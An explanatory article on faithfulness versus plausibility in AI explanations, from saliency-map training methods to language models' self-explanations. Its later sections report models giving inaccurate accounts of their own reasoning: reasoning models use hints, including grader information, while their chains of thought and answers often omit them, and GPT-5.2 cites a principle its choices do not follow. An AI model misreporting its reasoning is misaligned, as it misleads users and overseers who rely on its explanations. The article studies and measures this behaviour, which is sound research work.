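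The loss discourages the model from relying on the wrong parts of the input but doesn't require it to rely on the right ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because nobody can say in advance how large the gradients for the right parts should be. When a model already assigns high probability to its answer, tiny changes to the input should barely affect its output, even changes to parts it relies on.

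The four-patch photograph of the dog shows what the loss penalises. Suppose someone marks the grass and the sky as irrelevant, and $\lambda_1$ is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the drop from deleting each patch stands in for its gradient. The second term is then $0.40^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.160$, nearly all of it from the grass. The table, which omits the penalty on large weights, compares this classifier with two that rely on the face and lose only 0.05 without the grass.

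| Classifier | Probability of "dog" | Right answers | Right reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the grass | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.160 | 0.265 |
| Relies on the face | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.003 | 0.108 |
| Relies on the face, less sure | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.003 | 0.226 |

Even the less sure classifier has a lower total than the one that relies on the grass, so training favors it. If $\lambda_1$ were 0.1, the classifier that relies on the grass would have the lower total, 0.121 against 0.223, and training would favor that one instead.

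Designers usually choose settings like $\lambda_1$ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but that fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

### Has the dependence changed, or only the map?

Ross and colleagues state their method's assumption that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. If they don't, training can make the explanations look more like what people expect without changing what the model relies on.

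Suppose the dog classifier outputs a probability of 0.90 when the lawn is more than half green, and 0.50 otherwise. On a bright green lawn, a tiny change in colour doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. The lawn is therefore dark on a gradient-based map and the penalty disappears, even though deleting the lawn still lowers the probability by 0.40.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero when a model is far from changing its answer. *Right for Better Reasons* objects that gradients only approximate the boundary between one answer and another. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect the model.

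A designer therefore can't use the penalised map to check whether the penalty worked, and has to change the input or test on data without the shortcut. Ross and colleagues took the second approach with pictures of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each picture. Its shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level for digits without squares. If the network had only hidden its use of the squares, its test accuracy would have stayed low.

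They also combined tumour records with irrelevant measurements of iris flowers. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

These results show that the method can change what a model depends on under favourable conditions. The researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew exactly which parts to mark.

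### Better-placed maps are not always more faithful

Real shortcuts are harder to mark, and some methods try to improve the maps without any marking. Akter and colleagues tested one called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency on their brain tumour scans. If someone flips a scan, its map should flip too. For each scan $i$ in a training batch, the method minimises

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

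Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the map of scan $i$, transformed after the network produced it, and the map the network produced from the transformed scan $j$. The loss is small when a scan's two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other scans. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

The radiologists' tumour outlines played no part in training. Akter and colleagues used them only afterwards, to score the maps.

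| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point falls inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three faithfulness measures gave conflicting results. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and the third measure, which removes whole regions in order of their average attribution, stayed the same. Results also conflicted within a single tumour type, meningiomas, where insertion got worse (0.96 to 0.90) and deletion got much better (0.69 to 0.41).

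A radiologist would probably find the new maps more reassuring, but the results are not good evidence that the maps better show what the network uses. Consistent maps can still highlight a shortcut every time, which is a real possibility in a dataset where the tumour type can be predicted without the tumour.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two sets of maps come from different networks. A network that is less affected by missing pixels will get a worse deletion score even if its map is just as good. Comparing each map's score with the score from deleting pixels in random order on the same network would help separate the quality of the map from the network's sensitivity to missing pixels.

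Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed (the number that fixes a network's starting weights and other random choices in training). They repeated the training on five different divisions of the patients, but they don't treat the small rise in accuracy as an improvement. The training was meant to make the maps more consistent, but they didn't measure whether it had.

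### Training towards a place that is wrong on purpose

If a map can be better placed without being more faithful, it matters whether the training target was the right place. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) tested this in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* by also training networks to look at places that made no sense.

Talies and colleagues built networks that locate the tip of a growing crack in a sheet of aluminium, using measurements of how each point on the surface has moved. An ordinary network may focus on the path of the crack behind the tip, where the measurements often contain errors. The stress field around the tip is a better place to focus, and a standard formula describes it. The researchers calculated this field for each sample and used it as the target map, so nobody had to draw one.

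Training began with 30 rounds on the task alone, so that there was something to explain. After that, the loss also included the difference between the network's map and the target. One physical target marked the high-stress area evenly, and another faded gradually. The misleading targets were a square in the bottom right corner and fading patches in both right-hand corners. The researchers trained ten networks for each target and ten with no target.

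| Target | Error on validation data | Single crack tip found in a different experiment | Deletion score before → after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, even | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Stress field, fading | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

Lower is better for the error and the deletion score. With the physical targets, the networks made smaller errors and their maps became more faithful. The misleading targets drew the maps towards the corners, though these maps matched their targets less closely than the others matched the stress field, and they became less faithful. The errors were still no larger than those of unguided networks, so accuracy may not reveal that a designer has moved a map to a place that makes no sense.

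The evidence that misleading targets harm faithfulness is weaker than the evidence that good targets improve it. The misled networks ended with deletion scores about as good as those of the unguided networks, and looked worse mainly because they had started with better scores.

The middle column is the closest to a test on new conditions, since its experiment used a different specimen shape and load. Only the even stress field clearly helped there. The fading field did worse than no guidance, even though it gave the most faithful maps. These samples had no correct answers to compare with, so the column counts any answer with exactly one connected patch as a success, even if the patch is in the wrong place.

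Talies and colleagues report each network's results at its lowest validation error, so all these figures show the networks at their best. They also note that useful targets of this kind are rare.

### Copying the map from a clear photograph

Target maps can also come from a network that already produces good ones. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) took this approach with blurred photographs in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*. When they blurred a photograph of a man holding a fish, an ordinary network still classified it as "fish", but its Grad-CAM map moved from the fish to the man.

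To correct this, they ran an ordinary network on the clear photograph and saved its map, $\tilde{M}$. They then trained a new network on the blurred version with the loss

$$L = L_y(y, \hat{y}) + \omega\, L_M(\tilde{M}, \hat{M})$$

where $L_y$ measures errors in the answer and $L_M$ measures the difference between the new network's map $\hat{M}$ and the saved one. They built the Grad-CAM calculation into the new network as extra layers, so that errors in the map could adjust its weights. No person had to mark anything.

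Zhang and colleagues call the resulting maps faithful, but they measure faithfulness as the correlation between a map and the ordinary network's map of the clear photograph. The ordinary network's map of the man may have been faithful in the usual sense of reflecting the network's reasoning, and the researchers accept that such maps do reflect it.

Their score is closer to plausibility, but it compares the new network's maps with the ordinary network's maps of clear photographs instead of with human judgement. It assumes that the ordinary network's maps are right. If that network recognised fish by the hands holding them, the new network would learn to highlight hands.

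In one experiment, the training improved answers on blurred photographs up to 2.33 times as much as ordinary training on blurred photographs did. This is good evidence that the training changed the network itself and not only its maps, but it doesn't show that the network now relies on the areas its maps highlight.

The new maps also helped people. Zhang and colleagues showed 155 people blurred photographs with a proposed label and a map, and asked how likely they thought each of ten labels was. For slightly blurred photographs, the error rate was 18.2% with the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% with the new ones. For heavily blurred photographs, the new maps didn't improve people's answers, but people still rated them more helpful. The researchers warn that someone could use the same technique to make an unfair model look fair.

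### Does it cost accuracy?

If the best models rely on different parts of an image than people do, training them to match people might make them worse. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found some support for this worry in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They compared maps of the image regions that 84 networks relied on with maps from a game in which people revealed the parts of a photograph that would help a partner recognise it. They measured *alignment* as the correlation between a network's map and the human one, expressed as a percentage of the agreement between people.

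The most aligned network had an alignment of only 38%. Among networks more accurate than that one, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network got 85.8% of the photographs right and had an alignment of 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. The same pattern appeared with a smaller set of maps from a version of the game played by two people. This matters because the partner in the larger set was a neural network.

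Fel and colleagues then added the human maps to the training of four networks. Their loss compares only the areas with above-average attribution, at several levels of blur, and adjusts for the overall strength of each map. A vision transformer's alignment with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two other networks improved on both measures, and the fourth became much more aligned but only slightly more accurate.

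A separate experiment tested whether the networks used the highlighted parts as people do. In it, 199 people had about half a second to judge whether a photograph showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the retrained vision transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, although nobody had trained it to do that. The ordinary version needed more of the picture. This suggests that the retraining changed which parts of the image the network relied on, as well as which parts its map highlighted.

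Alignment with people didn't have to reduce accuracy in 2022, and the brain tumour and crack-tip studies found no loss either. A different way of getting tidier maps reduced accuracy much more. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used adversarial training, which alters each training picture slightly to cause the largest possible error and teaches the network to answer correctly anyway. They also blurred the network's internal feature maps. Both steps make saliency maps less noisy without using a target map.

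| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, pictures of clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, larger photographs | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Faithfulness, pictures of clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, small photographs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness, larger photographs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
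| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The faithfulness scores are for plain gradient maps and measure how far accuracy drops when the most highlighted pixels are removed, so higher is better. With smoothing, the scores were slightly to clearly better than with ordinary training.

The trust ratings come from 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. They saw maps for the clothing and the small photographs, without knowing which network had produced each one, and rated whether the explanation made them trust the classification. They rated the smoothed network's maps more than a point higher, although that network made about twice as many errors as the ordinary one on both kinds of picture.

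On small photographs altered to fool the networks, adversarial training with smoothing gave 53.9% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for ordinary training. But the students couldn't have learned this from the maps, so their ratings are not evidence that they trusted the better network. A designer who judged training methods by such ratings alone would choose a network that is much worse on normal pictures.

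### Removing a shortcut or discarding a real sign

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for why more accurate networks were less aligned with people. The networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may have exploited shortcuts in the collection of photographs. The case for retraining depends on which is true.

Suppose a designer retrains the lump classifier with a penalty for relying on anything outside the lump, and it is then right 85% of the time at both hospitals. The table shows invented results for the two versions of the example.

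| What the classifier used | Hospital A, before → after | Hospital B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Needle marks | 94% → 85% | 58% → 85% |
| A real sign of cancer | 94% → 85% | 92% → 85% |

Retraining makes the classifier much better at hospital B if it was using needle marks, but worse everywhere if it was using a real sign. Accuracy at hospital A falls in both cases, so that fall doesn't show that retraining was a mistake. The penalty also applies equally whether the tissue contains an artefact or a sign that people haven't yet recognised. A network trained in 2011 to ignore the tissue around breast tumours could have lost the features that turned out to predict survival best.

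A designer who has to decide without testing can compare the stakes. At hospital B, retraining gains 27 percentage points if the classifier used needle marks and loses 7 if it didn't. It is worth doing if the probability $p$ of needle marks satisfies

$$27p > 7(1-p)$$

which means a probability above about 21%. But a modest number of scans made before a biopsy could settle the question, and collecting them would usually be better than guessing.

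The designer could also penalise only the needle tracks and leave the rest of the surrounding tissue alone, because Ross and colleagues' loss lets people mark only what they know to be irrelevant. People don't have to mark every scan. In a small artificial test, marking about 5% of the training pictures was enough to make a network switch from one valid rule to another, and 50 marked pictures were enough when every training step included some of them.

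This approach fails if the needle track runs through the same tissue as the real sign. The marking covers everything in an area of the scan, so the penalty would discourage the model from using the sign as well as the track. In that case the designer needs scans without needle tracks.

When nobody knows the right reason, Ross and colleagues suggest training several models. The first trains normally. The second trains with a penalty on the input features that had the largest gradients in the first, and the third with a penalty on the features that either of them used. The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. In the digit experiment, the second model already ignored the grey squares, even though nobody had marked them. Later models partly went back to using them.

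For the lump classifier, this might produce one model that uses the surrounding tissue and another that uses the lump. Before discarding either model, the designer could ask a radiologist and a pathologist to examine both, and could test both on scans taken before a biopsy.

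## Do language models' explanations in words have the same problem?

An odd saliency map at least alerts people to a possible problem. A radiologist who sees a highlight beside the lump will ask what the classifier is using there. The explanations that language models such as ChatGPT and Claude give in words seldom look odd. A model that labels a photo "dog" will probably mention the snout and ears, whether or not the grass affected its answer.

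Language models train on enormous amounts of text that people wrote, including many explanations, so they can produce the reasons people expect for almost any answer. The designer doesn't have to do anything to make these reasons plausible, but it's much less clear whether they are faithful. They may have little to do with the answer even though they look right, whereas the explanation for the dog on the lawn looked wrong but might have been faithful.

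*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that demand for user-friendly interfaces was making these self-explanations more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that plausibility and faithfulness conflict more in language models than in simpler models.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, though it urges caution because the sample was small. The paper compared different models, and larger models may simply do better on both measures. Such a comparison also doesn't tell a user with only one model which of its explanations to believe.

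### How a model added 36 and 59

In one case, researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

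The researchers found that the model used a different method, with two parallel paths. An approximate path added something near 36 to something near 60 and produced a sum near 92. An exact path used only the last digits. The model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The internal account comes from a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each usually does several unrelated jobs. The method therefore has four steps:

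1. Train a *replacement model* to imitate the neurons' output using *features*, which often stand for something a person can name, such as "the sum ends in 5". The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run it on one prompt, with a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep only the important ones. The result is a diagram called an *attribution graph*.
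4. Change some of the features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the replacement model might reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit path on an academic citation, where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does.

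The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They therefore can't rule out that something like carrying also happened in a part of the model they didn't see. But when they traced the answer 95 in the same conversation in which the model explained itself, they found the two paths again.

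Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, so it describes carrying the 1, as many people have. It learns to add through whatever internal adjustments produce correct sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests the same explanation.

Sometimes the explanation and the computation do agree. In another test, a prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that she might have preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model, although the prompt didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a symptom of a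 different illness.

### A justification is not an account of the process

The explanation about carrying works as a *justification* of the model's answer, because anyone who follows it can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95. But the researchers had asked for an *account of the process*, and the explanation doesn't describe how the model produced the answer.

This mistake does little harm by the standard for misrepresentation, which concerns beliefs about what would change the output. A user who believes that the model carried the 1 will expect 36 + 58 to give 94, and the model's two paths also give 94. But the user might expect errors in the wrong places. Someone who forgets to carry gets 36 + 59 wrong but not 32 + 54, which needs no carrying. The model's answer to either sum could be wrong by ten if its approximate path were off by more than five.

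A justification does more harm when it omits something in the input that determined the answer. Income may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but the lender who cited it had refused the applicant because of their postcode.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers can create such cases by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they know that it mattered and can check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models this way. These models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without six kinds of hint. The hints included an answer suggested by the user, metadata attached to the question and information about how a grader would mark the answer.

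The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Models acknowledged a user's suggestion in 53.9% of cases, but hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5%.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier used the same six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a user shouldn't take length or detail as a sign of faithfulness.

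The problem is worse for users who read only the final answer, as most do, because it usually doesn't mention the hint. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But final answers may omit the hint because they are shorter, and a keyword search may count a chain of thought that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

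The exact rates depend heavily on the counting method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) considers this a general problem, because each way of measuring faithfulness makes different assumptions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models but still not entirely faithful.

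Few users will include grading information in a question, but many suggest an answer without meaning to. A doctor might write, "I think this lump is benign. Do you agree?" If the doctor's opinion sways the model towards "benign", the model may give only medical reasons, and the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

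An explanation can leave out a lot and still give people useful information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

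The explanations reduced the predictors' mistakes for every model, by between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of the possible improvement in both cases, averaged over three models in each family.

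| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that the models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But the other model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the benefit in each family, so most of what the predictors learned was reasons any capable model would have given for that answer. Such reasons are least useful when a model behaves unexpectedly.

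For 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors ended up wrong. In one example, a driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

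Most of the misleading explanations didn't seem to conceal a social bias like this. When the models predicted people's incomes, for instance, their explanations were misleading more often when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

These explanations seem to help people less than they help other language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older model. They then asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one.

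| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Confidence rose sharply, but people made only about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Some of the extra confidence might have come from practice, because the explanations always came in the second phase. Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and these agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so it is risky to assume that Mayne and colleagues' results would apply to people.

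Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a convincing detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. For example, one participant read that other jobs were more dangerous than a mail carrier's and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

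Showing users the step-by-step reasoning may not fix this. When language models made the predictions, chains of thought improved their accuracy slightly less than short explanations written after the answer did.

### Training models to report what they used

A designer could try to train a model to give more faithful explanations, but there is little evidence yet that this works. Mayne and colleagues cite several studies in which further training helped models describe internal information more accurately, and suggest that this might carry over to explanations. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made models acknowledge hints only modestly more often before the improvement levelled off.

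If training rewards explanations that users rate highly, the model will learn to give convincing reasons, which it can already do. Mayne and colleagues propose rewarding explanations that improve predictions of the model's answers to related questions. This reward would have penalised GPT-5.2's explanation of the driving dilemma, no matter how respectable its principle sounded.

A model could make its explanation true and earn that reward either by reporting that the victims' sex affected its choice or by starting to follow the principle it had stated and going straight in both cases. Changing the choice seems better in this dilemma, but a model that relies on a real, unfamiliar sign of disease could become less accurate if it started to follow the textbook explanation it gives.

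### Checking a stated reason

Designers who can't retrain a model can still test its explanations by changing the inputs that the explanations mention. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) presents a systematic way to do this. One language model changes one concept in a question, such as a patient's age, and the model under test answers the new version. The method then uses a statistical model to estimate how much each concept affects the answers, and compares these estimates with the concepts that the explanations imply were important. On one task the explanations left out the influence of social bias, and on medical questions some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers.

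Suppose a language model screens loan applications and refuses one, with the explanation that the applicant's income is too low. The model's answers can vary, so the designer runs each version of the application 100 times. The results here are invented.

| Change to the application | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Different phone number | 89 |
| Income raised from €30,000 to €45,000 | 86 |
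| Different postcode | 25 |

The explanation is wrong in two ways. It cites income, but changing the income made little more difference than changing the phone number, which shouldn't matter. It also omits the postcode, which mattered most. Testing only the stated reason would have revealed the first fault but not the second, so the test should also include details that the explanation doesn't mention.

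Changing one detail at a time can still miss an effect, since income might matter a great deal for applicants with a different postcode, or only above €60,000. Mayne and colleagues make a similar criticism of tests that vary one concept at a time. When they applied Matton's method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They prefer to compare real cases that differ in one or two details, which a lender with many past applications could also do.

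These tests can't check every explanation. Changing the numbers in an addition problem wouldn't easily show whether a model had carried the 1, because it would normally get the same sum either way. Looking inside the model might settle it, but Anthropic reports that understanding the result takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A designer who can't check whether an explanation describes the model's actual process should avoid presenting it as though it does.

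### Showing the test next to the text

The designer can show the results of such a test beside the model's explanation. For a longer input, the designer could leave out one sentence at a time (occlusion) and highlight the sentences whose removal changes the answer most. In the lump example, this would highlight "I think this lump is benign", and the doctor could ask again without that sentence.

The highlights have the usual weaknesses of attribution, but they come from the model's behaviour rather than its ability to write a good explanation, so a conflict between the highlights and the written explanation is informative. The designer shouldn't leave users to resolve that conflict, since a fluent paragraph may well persuade them more than a highlighted sentence. For the refused loan, the display could read, "The model cited income, but changing the postcode affected the decision far more."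 If the lender has to give the applicant a true explanation, it can't use the model's sentence about income.

### Labelling the text for what it is

If a designer knows only that the text is a reasonable argument for the answer, the label should present it as an argument. The explanation of 36 + 59 should therefore be labeled "How to check this answer" rather than "How the model got this answer". The designer can also instruct the model to write "Add the ones, then carry the 1" instead of "I added the ones", which would be a claim about what happened.

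| What the designer has found | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| The argument is sound, but nobody has tested the model | "Reasons that support this answer" |
| Changing the details it names changes the answer | "Changing these details changed the answer" |
| Changing those details has little effect | "These reasons did not determine the answer" |

A label like "Reasons that support this answer" is most useful when users can judge the argument for themselves. Almost anyone can check a sum, and a doctor can often check a list of symptoms against a diagnosis. A patient usually can't, and may take the label to mean that these reasons produced the answer. The designer could ask a few patients what they think the label means, and add "The model may have used other information" if they misread it. A loan applicant needs to know what to change, so even a label that everyone understands isn't enough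 for a loan decision.

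## How can a designer test whether users were helped or misled?

Asking a few patients what they think a label means can reveal a misunderstanding, but testing a whole design requires several measures, because a map can score well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What to calculate | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expectation | Overlap between the map and the region people marked as relevant | Whether the model depends on that region |
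| Faithfulness | Change in the output after altering the highlighted parts, compared with altering other parts | What users conclude from the map |
| Simulatability | Share of the model's outputs people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share without it | Whether those outputs are right |
| Appropriate reliance | How often people follow right answers, and how often they overrule wrong ones | Whether people know what the answers depend on |

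Even together, agreement and faithfulness are weak evidence that a particular output is right. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, Chen and Nordling (2026) measured both for models that estimate a person's pulse from a video of their face. Such a model should use the skin, whose colour changes slightly with each heartbeat. Among clips of one participant in one recording condition, neither measure was related to the accuracy of the estimate. In dim light, the best explanation method's median skin coverage fell to 0.18. Movement caused no such drop but made the estimates far worse, so a designer who checked only for unusual explanation maps would have missed the loss of accuracy.

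### Agreement over many cases

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) defines three ways to measure agreement. Let $G$ be the set of pixels people marked as relevant and $S$ the set the map highlights. Most maps need a cut-off to determine $S$, such as one standard deviation above the average attribution.

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

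Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the region people marked and the area the saliency map highlights, divided by the total area the two cover. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the marked region that the map highlights, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the marked region. Suppose people mark 40 squares of a grid covering a dog, and the map highlights 20 squares, 15 of them on the dog. IoU is 15/45, or 0.33, GTC is 0.38 and SC is 0.75. Most of the highlighted area is on the dog, but it covers less than half of the dog.

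Boggust and colleagues sort cases into eight patterns by these numbers and whether the output was correct. When the score is zero, the model may have correctly recognised a locomotive from the tracks around it, or wrongly labelled an image "arctic fox" because of the snow. Sorting thousands of cases this way is much less likely to mislead a designer than inspecting a few hand-picked ones.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average such scores over a whole dataset. For $N$ cases with individual scores $A_i$,

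$$\text{explanation alignment} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

Alignment can be measured with IoU or with a simpler score, which is 1 if the brightest point of the map falls inside the marked region and 0 otherwise. In one test, two networks were trained to recognise smiles, one of them on photographs that strongly linked smiling with black hair. That network was right 93.6% of the time on test photographs with a similar bias, but the brightest point of its map was never on the mouth. For the other network, trained on balanced photographs, it was on the mouth 26.3% of the time. Measuring alignment exposed the problem without anyone having to suspect hair colour.

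Explanation alignment compares models using the same saliency method, so it measures the models rather than the quality of the explanations. A faithful map of the biased network would score zero because it would highlight hair, but an unfaithful one could score perfectly by highlighting the mouth. Boggust and colleagues treat the faithfulness of saliency methods as a separate question.

The score also depends on the saliency method. Across 195 image classifiers, average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients. With Grad-CAM, which Bang and colleagues could apply to 150 of them, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. A designer could therefore raise the score by switching methods, without changing the model. The classifiers also included accurate ones with low alignment and inaccurate ones with high alignment.

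The score also depends on which region the designer marks. Three networks trained on the same balanced photographs of faces were each right 92% to 93% of the time. The brightest point was on the mouth in 84% of photographs for one of them and in 0.2% for another, which mostly used the nose. A low score may mean only that the model used a different good feature from the one the designer marked.

### What to put in the gap

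For deletion and insertion tests, the designer has to decide what replaces the missing pixels. The usual choice is black for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the same.

The fill colour can change which map wins. Suppose a model's score is three times the brightness of the grass plus the brightness of the sky, and the grass has brightness 4 and the sky 9. Filling the grass with black (brightness 0) lowers the score by 12, and filling the sky with black lowers it by 9. With dark grey (brightness 3), the score drops by 3 for the grass and 6 for the sky. A map that ranks the grass first therefore wins with black and loses with grey, although the model is the same.

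In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that even for such simple models, the best attribution method depends on the fill. They also tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, and the deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill.

Some fills hide little of the image region they cover. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight colour fills with LIME on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important region with any of them. LIME can miss an important region when the fill resembles the original colour, or when the outline of the filled area reveals what was there. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each region with its own average colour hid less than filling every region with the same colour. The difference grew when the image was split into more regions, because the colour within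 each one was more uniform.

The size and shape of the regions also matter. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that covering irregular patches of similar colour affected a vision transformer more than covering small squares, probably because the patches were larger on average. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), methods that highlight such patches did best when only the highlighted area remained. When that area was removed from ImageNet photographs, they did worse than random, probably because the gap still had the object's shape.

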